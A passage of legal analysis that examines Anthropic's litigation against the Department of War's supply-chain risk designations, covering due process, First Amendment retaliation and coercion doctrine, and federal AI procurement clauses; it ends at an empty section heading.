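These rights depend on some connection to the United States. In 2002 the court rejected a due process claim from two Irish groups because they had not shown property or a presence in the country. An AI laboratory with no American office, assets or customers might therefore have no claim. Lin suggested that section 3252 lacks the usual procedures because Congress presumably expected most adversaries to be foreigners without due process rights.

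The newest case in the series involves Hesai, which makes lidar, sensors that measure distance with laser light. The Department had put the company back on a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorization act. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Department should first have given Hesai the unclassified basis for the proposed listing and a meaningful chance to respond. The listing fit the stigma-plus pattern because it harmed Hesai's reputation and excluded it from certain contracts and federal assistance. The court rejected the Department's argument that national security categorically excused it from giving notice first, and would not treat the violation as harmless.

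The court decided *Hesai* on August 18, 2026, while Anthropic's case was waiting for a decision. The next day Anthropic sent the judges a letter attaching a new ruling, almost certainly *Hesai*.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had already found a probable due process violation in March, when the Northern District of California (2026) granted the preliminary injunction. She made the finding final in August, holding that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest, that the government's procedure had created a serious risk of error, and that the government had not shown any urgency that would excuse it.

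The stigma is clear, since the government had declared an American company a danger to national security and Hegseth had accused it of "duplicity" and "betrayal". Popularity with consumers is little help with a defence contractor whose lawyers are deciding whether it may keep using Claude, though there is some evidence of that popularity. Amodei told his staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had risen to second place in the App Store. The legal loss was also large. Lawfare pointed out before the lawsuits began that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened the company's access to basic commercial infrastructure as well as its government work.

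Due process requires notice of the grounds for a penalty as well as the penalty itself. The government could argue that Hegseth gave Anthropic notice when he delivered his ultimatum at the February 24 meeting, three days before the deadline, but the ultimatum warned only of the penalty. According to the undisputed account of the meeting in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or vulnerable to compromise. Anthropic could not have guessed that it needed to prove it had no backdoor.

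The letter announcing the section 3252 designation did little to fix this. It took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the company did not receive the documents behind it until after it had sued. Those documents contained the mistaken claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, an error that a short written reply could have corrected.

The government's own timetable also made urgency hard to show. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the Department later gave its staff 180 days to remove it, which left ample time for a 30-day comment period. The Department can fairly answer that removing software from military systems takes time, which is a reason to start early. That explains why it might want to begin planning at once, but not why it could not send Anthropic the four-page memorandum first.

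### Exclusion first, hearing afterwards

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond, but Hegseth postponed that opportunity by invoking the exception for an "urgent national security interest". In April the D.C. Circuit called the meaning of that phrase a "novel and difficult" question and said it had found no precedent that shed much light on it.

In the same April order, the judges reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts. That is an odd description of a stigma-plus claim, which exists because a false official label does damage of its own. But the order dealt only with temporary relief, and the court did not rule on the constitutional claim until September.

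As Bot Mutiny reported, the majority held in September that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless, so the opinion did not need to define urgency under the statute. The Department had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

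The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear the company after excluding it. The majority wrote that the Department had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. The court relied on this need for speed even though it left open whether Hegseth had met the statute's test for urgency.

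The majority's position on harmless error is stronger than it may first appear. By June the Department had Anthropic's sworn evidence that the company could not reach a deployed model, and Hegseth still did not change his mind. Under the majority's broad reading of section 4713, he had no legal reason to. A hearing is most useful when the parties disagree about facts, and Anthropic did not deny that it trains limits into its models or that it had refused the contract term.

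But the Secretary's answer in June is poor evidence of what he would have done in early March. By June he had announced that his decision was "final", and the government was defending it in two courts. The appeals court had heard oral argument on May 19, two weeks before he ruled on the request. Granting the request would have meant conceding the case. The Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a case about a security guard dismissed for failing to disclose a conviction. The Court observed that an employee's only meaningful chance to persuade the person making the decision is likely to come before the dismissal takes effect.

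TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) made a broader objection, that the Department had followed neither the section 4713 process nor the one required to "effectively debar" a company. Courts have long worried about agencies that shut a contractor out in practice while avoiding the formal debarment rules. If an agency can label a contract dispute urgent, exclude the supplier and then spend three months hearing its objections, it can inflict much of the harm of a debarment before it has considered a reply. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case.

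*Hesai* is the most awkward precedent for the majority, because one panel of the D.C. Circuit must follow the earlier decisions of another. The two rulings came less than six weeks apart, and a Chinese sensor maker received more protection than an American AI company. The rulings can be reconciled. In *Hesai* the Department claimed a general exemption for national security, while in Anthropic's case Hegseth invoked an exception that Congress had written for urgent needs. Anthropic also received a full round of reconsideration before the court ruled. The government relied on that difference in September when it told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic. In a passage quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), it stressed the "post-designation process" under section 4713.

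The distinction works only if somebody checks the claim of urgency. In the 2001 Iranian case, the court required the Secretary of State to show why notice could not come first. If an agency can meet that requirement by signing a finding, and a later refusal to reconsider cures any mistake in the finding, the agency can skip prior notice whenever it likes.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its petition for rehearing, says the panel's decision puts US businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Cutting off a supplier before hearing its reply makes that risk worse, because a supplier that knows this will happen has more reason to give in during the negotiation. The full court could address this without deciding what "manipulate" means by holding that the urgent procedure requires specific evidence of a danger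 that would arrive before an ordinary notice period ended.

### An update due tonight

Suppose that at six in the evening a Department engineer checks a new model due to go live on an air defence system at midnight. The file's cryptographic hash does not match the one the developer supplied, so somebody has changed the file.

The Department does not have to install the model while it waits for a reply. The Supreme Court allowed emergency action before a hearing in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), where city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. The owner could sue for damages later if the inspectors were wrong. Under *Mathews*, the risk that even a short delay might lead to deaths outweighs the harm of a mistake.

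But the emergency justifies only what is needed to meet it. The Department can refuse the update and keep running the version it has already tested, which burdens the developer very little and requires no designation. It can also telephone the developer. The mismatch shows only that the file changed. An intruder might have changed it, or a cloud provider might have repackaged it without telling anyone.

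The case for secrecy is much stronger if the evidence points to the developer itself, because a warning might give the culprits time to destroy records or corrupt something else. This is the situation that the urgent procedure in section 4713 fits best. Both Lin's approach and the majority's would probably allow the Department to exclude the company that night. Even under section 3252, the Constitution would require notice once the danger had passed.

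That point might come within days. Once the bad file is isolated and the access logs are copied, the Department could send the developer both hashes and the unclassified logs and ask for an explanation. If the tip came from an intelligence source, the Department could keep the source's identity secret. Ideally, the reply should go to an official who has not already announced that the decision is final.

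Michael's memorandum predicted what Anthropic might do at some unspecified time. There was no corrupted file or midnight deadline, and the Department could have declined new versions of Claude during a 30-day notice period. The best argument for acting at once is that contractors might have spent that month building Claude into more military systems, in the middle of a conflict, making it harder to remove later. That risk was real, but the Department could have avoided much of it by telling contractors to pause new work with Claude until it had read Anthropic's reply.

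## When is a penalty unlawful retaliation for speech?

The designations would have been unlawful even after a full hearing if the Department's purpose was to punish Anthropic for speaking. Under the First Amendment, officials may not penalize someone for protected speech, even with a measure they could lawfully take for another reason. A county can usually let a contract expire without giving a reason, but it cannot do so because the contractor criticized the county commissioners. Lawyers call such a penalty retaliation, and most retaliation cases depend on proving why officials acted.

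In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin applied a three-part test. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in the response. The burden then shifts to the government, which can win by proving that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate. Lin took this step from *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). She added that proving the government could have done the same thing is not enough.

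The reason for this defence is clearest in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board declined to rehire Fred Doyle, a teacher who had phoned a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court let the board try to show that it would have made the same decision without the phone call. Otherwise, an employee who expected to lose his job could protect himself by calling a reporter first.

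### The speech and its chilling effect

The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because Anthropic's statements were all connected to a contract negotiation. She disagreed, reasoning that the limits on military use of AI are a matter of public concern and that a company does not lose its right to discuss them by also seeking a contract. She cited *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's pay bargaining as a subject of great public importance, and *Vullo* (2024), a case about official pressure on a speaker's business partners.

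Lin treated both Anthropic's public statements and its private explanations to the Department as protected speech. She did not have to decide whether Claude's design is also speech.

The test is whether the penalty would deter an ordinary speaker, so Anthropic could meet it even if it kept speaking. The government did not dispute the chilling effect. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue. In a brief supporting the company, 38 people who work on AI wrote that the government's actions discouraged "professional debate" about the technology's risks. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment.

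Both courts agreed on these two elements. In a passage reproduced by Reason, Judge Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was plainly a serious enough penalty. But they disagreed about whether the speech caused the exclusion.

### The evidence of motive

Lin began with the two posts of February 27. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men also accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Department. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Department change suppliers.

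Lin's reading is doubtful, at least for Trump's post. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to strong-arm the Department and "force them to obey their Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract. Her argument is stronger where she asked why the government had announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process. She thought that made little sense unless officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

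Michael's memorandum is better evidence than either post, because he wrote it to justify the designation. He complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had used the negotiations for its own public relations, and he also remarked on its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The official who assessed the risk had therefore named the company's speech as part of it, which Lin called "direct evidence" of motive. Plaintiffs in retaliation cases often have to infer motive from timing and stray comments.

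But the public dispute was only one of several reasons Michael gave. Lin wrote that the risk had escalated "principally" because of it, although Michael had listed the contract terms first and had not ranked his reasons. The memorandum therefore shows that speech was a factor, but not that it was the decisive one.

The government can also argue that Michael treated the speech as evidence of danger rather than punishing Anthropic for it. If a supplier told a newspaper that it planned to corrupt military software, the Department could act on the admission. Anthropic's public statements contained no such admission. On February 26 Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

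The complaint about taking private talks to the press is also weak, because the Department did the same. News reports quoted Hegseth on the dispute, and Amodei complained to Michael about public statements by "senior administration officials".

### Would the Department have punished a silent refusal?

The government's main defence was that the Department "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. On this view, refusing a contract term is conduct, and talking about the refusal does not turn it into protected speech. Otherwise, any supplier in a contract dispute could gain constitutional protection by issuing a press release.

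*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, agreed that the refusal was not speech but added that Anthropic could still win by showing that officials were motivated by a wish to retaliate. The government therefore has to show both that the refusal was conduct and that this conduct explains the penalty.

Its best evidence is the meeting of February 24. Amodei had already published his essay and spoken to the *New York Times*, yet Hegseth still told him he could avoid punishment by accepting the "all lawful uses" term. The undisputed account of the meeting does not mention any demand that Amodei stop speaking. Hegseth named the penalties for refusing in advance, and three days later he and Trump imposed much the same ones. This makes it hard to argue that Hegseth invented the contract dispute afterwards as an excuse.

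The D.C. Circuit majority found this kind of evidence convincing. Katsas observed that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still given it a contract in 2025. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas acknowledged the "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post but read it as mainly about business, because it called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business". The majority could "discern no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion.

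Lin gave several reasons for rejecting the same defence. The Department had tolerated the two bans for two years, and the record showed no concern about the company's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. The government pointed to an email in which Michael mentioned "trust", but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

She also relied on the government's statement that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what its contract said. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing on February 27. That reading gives the statement too much weight, because the government's lawyers wrote it months later and it contradicts the offer Hegseth had made at the meeting. Even if the government had reasons for the penalty besides the refusal, Anthropic's speech was not necessarily one of them.

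Lin's argument about the continuing negotiations is better. The government claimed that it would have stopped negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had really objected to them. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei and thought a deal was close, so he evidently did not think the disagreement over terms was hopeless. She inferred that the public punishment was a response to Anthropic's public criticism. Hegseth may instead have used the penalty to pressure Anthropic into signing, which would weaken the retaliation claim but make the Department's conduct look more like coercion.

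### How two courts read one history

Katsas reasoned that speech was not the cause, because Anthropic had spoken out for years without being punished. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, reasoning that the restrictions were not the cause because Anthropic had also kept them for years without being punished.

Both arguments leave out a change in circumstances. The Department had accepted the restrictions before it made "all lawful uses" a firm demand with a deadline, and the advocacy it had tolerated from Anthropic was mostly about AI in general. A department may tolerate a supplier's essays on democracy but resent public criticism of its own demands during a negotiation. The majority described the relevant speech partly as support for more AI regulation, which made it easier to conclude that the Department did not care about it.

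The timing also cannot settle whether the penalty was retaliation for speech. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both Anthropic's final refusal and a public criticism of the Department, so what happened the next day could have been a response to the refusal or to the criticism.

Because the evidence is mixed, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without the company's speech. Katsas wrote that the company "must prove" that its speech caused the penalty. In the passage reproduced by Reason, he does not shift the burden to the government or mention Michael's complaint about the press, which is Anthropic's strongest evidence.

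Lin's ruling also has a weakness, because she decided the question on summary judgment and judges often leave disputes about motive for trial. The Ninth Circuit may think she should have done so here, at least for the designation.

The two courts also examined different penalties. The majority considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain, while Lin considered that kind of exclusion along with the government-wide ban and the boycott. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Department would want another supplier, but not why the National Endowment for the Arts had to stop using Claude. Lin had made a similar point in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She wrote that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, and she called the measures "classic illegal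 First Amendment retaliation". Michael called that ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

This difference does not fully reconcile the rulings. Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the section 4713 designation and for largely the same reasons.

Judge Henderson did not reach the retaliation claim in her dissent. In April she had joined an order that described Anthropic's refusal of the Department's terms as the "impetus" for the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. That order dealt only with temporary relief, so it does not show how she would decide the claim. No appeals judge has yet accepted the retaliation claim.

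Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's petition cites Hegseth's remarks about "defective altruism" and "ideology", and Lin's finding of direct evidence. Anthropic argues that the majority found no retaliatory intent despite the Department's own words.

### When hostile remarks are not enough

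Officials often insult their opponents, and a court that treated every insult as proof of retaliation would block many ordinary decisions. The Ninth Circuit faced this problem earlier in 2026 in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The president had cited national security in an executive order ending collective bargaining at many agencies, and federal employees' unions challenged the order. Talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks about the unions.

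As Lin described the decision, the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns". The Ninth Circuit concluded that the President would have issued it even if he had not been hostile to the unions, so the remarks did not make it unlawful.

Lin had to follow that decision or distinguish it. She wrote that Anthropic's case "bears no resemblance" to it, because the hostile language was in the challenged actions themselves and the government had not shown a legitimate security reason for such broad measures. The contrast is clear for the posts, since Hegseth imposed the boycott and denounced Anthropic's rhetoric in the same text. It is less clear for the formal designation, which came several days later with its own written justification. But that justification included Michael's complaint about the press, and a risk assessment is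 much more closely tied to the government's decision than a sheet of talking points is.

The D.C. Circuit majority treated Hegseth's language more as the Ninth Circuit had treated the talking points. Katsas set the insults aside and looked for a business reason behind them. This approach protects officials who make a proper decision and then describe it crudely. It also makes retaliation hard to prove when an official punishes a critic and has a plausible business reason.

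### The weaker protection of contractors

The government has more freedom to respond to speech by people it pays. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it reached that result by weighing his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, so another employee could lose under the same test.

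In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this approach to independent contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and lost his contract after criticizing its commissioners. Under the ruling, contractors can sue for retaliation, but the government may win even if it acted because of their speech. For example, a public hospital could probably drop an advertising agency that told newspapers to avoid the hospital, because the agency could no longer do its job.

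Lin held that this weaker protection did not apply to Anthropic. She reasoned that the *Pickering* balance covers the government's decisions as an employer or buyer, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. Trump and Hegseth had gone further by shutting Anthropic out of every federal agency and ordering private companies to stop dealing with it, which no ordinary buyer can do. Lin also thought that making an example of Anthropic was a way to control other AI companies and contractors, which is closer to regulating than to buying.

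At the July hearing, the government's lawyer made Judge Lin's analysis easier by conceding that the *Pickering* balance does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts, and that the court should consider the challenged actions as a whole. If Lin had considered the designation alone, the government would have had a better argument for *Pickering*, because a designation limits whom the Department buys from.

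Lin applied the balance anyway and reached the same result. The government argued that a contractor's objections to its own contract terms were not a matter of public concern. She replied that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, a subject that went well beyond a "single contract".

The government's side of the balance was its need to protect military systems from a supplier it no longer trusted. Lin accepted that national security is an important interest but found that the measures went far beyond addressing any risk of a secretly corrupted model. She also found that the Department had been wrong about Anthropic's technical access and had kept seeking a deal with the company. If the designation were considered alone, the points about access and negotiations would still count against it, but the point about breadth would count for much less because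 it mainly concerns the boycott and the government-wide ban.

At the hearing, Lin also asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The answer should be no even under *Umbehr*, because silencing critics is not a legitimate interest for the government to weigh as a buyer.

Lin granted Anthropic judgment on its retaliation claim against every defendant except those that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration. She did not decide its related claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

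### Two vendors, one refusal

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell the Department similar models with the same restrictions. Both refuse the "all lawful uses" term on the same day. Alder's chief executive declines in a short email, while Birch's chief executive explains the refusal in a newspaper interview. The Department designates only Birch.

Both companies refused, so the refusal cannot explain why they were treated differently. Birch would have a strong claim unless the Department could point to something else, such as Birch's software running in more sensitive systems. An official's statement that the interview had made him distrust Birch would not be enough unless Birch had said something in it that revealed a real danger. Otherwise, the Department would still be penalizing Birch for its speech.

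Now suppose the Department designates both companies on the same day, for the same written reasons. Birch's retaliation claim probably fails, even if an official privately called its chief executive arrogant, because Alder's designation is good evidence that Birch would have been designated even if it had stayed silent. Both companies could still argue that refusing a term does not make a vendor a supply chain risk, and Lin and Henderson would probably agree.

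| What the Department does | Birch's retaliation claim |
|---|---|
| Designates only Birch | Strong, unless another difference explains the choice |
| Designates both at once for the same reasons | Weak |
| Designates both but orders contractors to boycott only Birch | Weak against the designation, strong against the boycott |
| Designates Birch, then Alder after Birch sues | Still fairly strong, because the Department may have added Alder to defend the lawsuit |

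Alder might also have a claim if its email had explained its moral objections and the Department had punished it for them. Private speech can be protected too. In *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a teacher did not lose her First Amendment protection by complaining to her principal in private. A vendor that refuses without giving reasons is therefore a safer comparison.

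The courts had no similar vendor to compare with Anthropic because, according to Hegseth, no other vendor had raised the same concerns. His January memorandum covered every AI supplier, which suggests that the demand itself was not aimed at Anthropic. But a uniform demand does not prove that the Department would have imposed the same penalty on anyone who refused it. A draft designation from before the dispute became public would have been much better evidence, but the record did not contain one.

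## When do threats and contract conditions become unlawful coercion?

A retaliation claim normally follows a penalty, but officials can often get what they want without imposing one. They can hint at punishment until the developer gives in, or make the demand a condition of a contract the developer wants. The Supreme Court has developed separate rules for threats and for conditions, and both leave the government considerable freedom.

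### From persuasion to threat

Officials may criticize a company harshly and urge it to change, but the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) went further. It sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered harmful to the young. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributor of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions and told it that the local police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to check on the distributor's response. The distributor stopped supplying the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and had not complied voluntarily.

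The Supreme Court unanimously applied that rule to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, was investigating insurance that the NRA offered its members. Some of it broke state law. But according to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be "less interested" in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The Court held that Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not use her powers to punish its advocacy, whether by threatening Lloyd's or by offering it a favour.

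A plaintiff must allege conduct that a reasonable person could, in context, understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider four factors, none of them decisive. The table applies these factors to both cases and to Hegseth's February meeting with Amodei.

| Factor | *Bantam Books* | *Vullo*, as the NRA alleged | The February meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
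| Tone | Notices "phrased virtually as orders" | A private offer of leniency | Praise for Claude, then a deadline |
| Authority | Could recommend prosecution | Could investigate insurers, charge them and negotiate fines | Could exclude suppliers from Department contracts |
| Consequence mentioned | Prosecution | Enforcement over unrelated violations | Designation and loss of federal work, or a compulsory order |
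| Reaction | The distributor stopped supplying the books | Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA | Anthropic refused |

Hegseth plainly made a threat, and Anthropic's refusal does not by itself make the threat lawful. A federal appeals court observed in *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) that a threat can be unlawful even if the recipient ignores it.

It is much less clear that Hegseth was trying to suppress speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken an advocacy group, while Hegseth wanted a contract term. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would cover his ultimatum only if he was also trying to silence Anthropic, or if the limits on Claude are themselves expression. TechNet argued the second point in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, saying that the Department had tried to make Anthropic "alter its expressive product". In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin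 used *Vullo* for the narrower point that officials who set out to suppress speech cannot defend themselves by saying that they interfered only with business relationships.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic is closer to *Vullo*, because it pressured other companies to abandon a speaker. NetChoice, a technology trade group, summarizes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion in *Vullo* as saying that a retaliation test may suit such cases better than the rules on censorship. Those rules fit better when officials make a company suppress the speech itself, as the Rhode Island commission did. An order to stop a chatbot from discussing some subject would be closer to the Rhode Island case.

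The NRA failed to win damages because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity. This defence protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. It does not prevent a court from issuing an injunction, which is what a developer facing a current threat would want.

### Why users usually cannot sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Standing is hard to establish when the government pressures someone other than the plaintiff, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows. During the pandemic, officials had urged social media companies to do more about false claims on vaccines and elections. Two states and five users sued, arguing that officials had pressured the companies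 into censoring them.

In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something a particular defendant did. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts like the plaintiffs' and had begun doing so before most of their contacts with the officials. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had started restricting her content before nearly all of its communications with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government's campaign had largely subsided by the time she sued.

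A developer that receives a threat avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't have to guess why another company acted, it would suffer the penalty itself, and an order against the official would remove the threat.

A developer's users are in a much weaker position than the developer to challenge government pressure. If a developer dropped its ban on domestic surveillance after a meeting at the Pentagon, a customer who objected would have to prove that the meeting caused the change, though the developer might simply have wanted the contract. She would also have to show that an injunction against the officials would help her. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court noted that platforms could keep enforcing their policies after the pressure ended, even those they had first adopted because of it. Likewise, the developer could still choose not to restore the ban after an injunction.

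People who fear the surveillance itself may also have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law they thought would let the government intercept their calls with contacts abroad, but the Supreme Court held that their fears were too speculative to give them standing. Users also cannot easily claim a right to hear what a model would have told them, because *Murthy* requires a specific connection between listener and speaker.

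Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Murthy* dissent that the ruling would show officials how to get away with censorship if they were subtle enough. His concern applies strongly to AI companies. If a developer quietly gives in to government pressure, the only company with a good case has chosen not to sue, and the people who relied on its safeguard may never learn what happened.

### What a buyer may require

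The government can pressure a supplier without threatening it, by making acceptance of its terms a condition of the contract. But under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if they had no right to the benefit. For example, if a county may not drop a contractor for criticizing it, it also may not require his silence as a condition of renewal.

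*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) favours the government. Federal regulations barred family planning projects from using their grants for abortion counselling or referrals. Clinics could still provide both through programmes physically and financially separate from the funded project. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had only decided which activities to pay for.

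The government lost in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and most also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups challenged only the second condition, fearing that such a policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes on preventing infection. The Court struck that condition down. An organization cannot profess a belief to get a grant and then disown it elsewhere, so the condition also controlled what the groups said with their own money and on their own time.

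Under these cases, the government can specify the AI model it buys, but it is much harder for it to control what the developer says or does for everyone else. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted in the 2013 case that the line is "hardly clear", since an agency can describe almost any condition as part of its programme. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government could choose partners who believed in its aims. The Department could similarly argue that a military may reasonably want suppliers committed to its mission, and may doubt that a company that publicly objects to some of its methods will do its best work.

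A developer may sell the same model to everyone, so a condition in a small government contract could determine what millions of private customers get. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), where it struck down Congress's ban on editorials by public broadcasters that received federal grants. It did so partly because a station that got only one percent of its income from the grants could not editorialize at all, even with private money.

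The government can argue that it has not forbidden the developer to build a second version. The clinics in *Rust* had to pay for separate offices and accounts, but those cost far less than training another large model. *Rust* fits well if the two versions differ only in their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), because a second version is then cheap. If the developer would have to train the whole model again, the condition looks more like the ban on editorials.

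### The federal rules for buying AI

The most demanding rule is the Department's "any lawful use" term, in Hegseth's January memorandum. Neither of Anthropic's lawsuits asked a court to set that memorandum aside, so the rulings leave it in place. The memorandum specifies what the Department buys, which is the kind of condition *Rust* allows. A term like this removes contractual bans such as Anthropic's. Whether it also requires a developer to train out the model's refusals depends on the rest of the contract.

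The rules for civilian agencies began with concern about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. In December the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying them. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

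A buyer can insist on accurate answers. The ban on ideological judgments is harder to assess, because an official has to decide which judgments are ideological. A rule against describing a disputed policy as settled fact seems safe, but a rule enforced only against opinions the administration dislikes would not be. The order reduces the risk by telling agencies to hesitate before regulating models in the private market, and by letting vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as a system prompt. But the guidance addresses what "developers" build into a model, so a company with one model for all its customers might have to change it for everyone.

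The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written a standard contract clause. Its first draft came out on March 6, 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). That was a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, although the draft was dated February. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explained that it would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. These provisions would have covered contractual bans and many of the refusals trained into the system.

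The draft would also have put smaller companies in a difficult position. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though the firm had bought access to the AI on click-through terms it could not negotiate.

GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on policy-based refusals in June. Jenner & Block reported that the revised licence covered only the work defined in the contract and the product's commercially available features. The final clause, which GSA issued in the autumn, also omitted most of the earlier language about "unbiased AI principles" and partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts"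 to design and train a model that gives accurate, objective answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty.

The clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rule. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

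Two provisions could still matter to a developer with safety restrictions. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. A developer's ban on mass surveillance would conflict with the clause only if the contract otherwise entitled the agency to that use, so the override matters much less without the broad licence in the March draft. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and Will noted that it can suspend use of a model at any time. These powers are lawful on their face, because a customer may test what it buys and stop using it, but an official could misuse them to punish a critic and cite the clause as justification.

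The clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. A developer could therefore lose a military contract for keeping a restriction and have to notify a civilian customer if it removed one.

A company can protest solicitation terms like these at the Court of Federal Claims, but under *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), it generally loses the right to object to an obvious defect if it waits until bidding has closed.

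### Three demands

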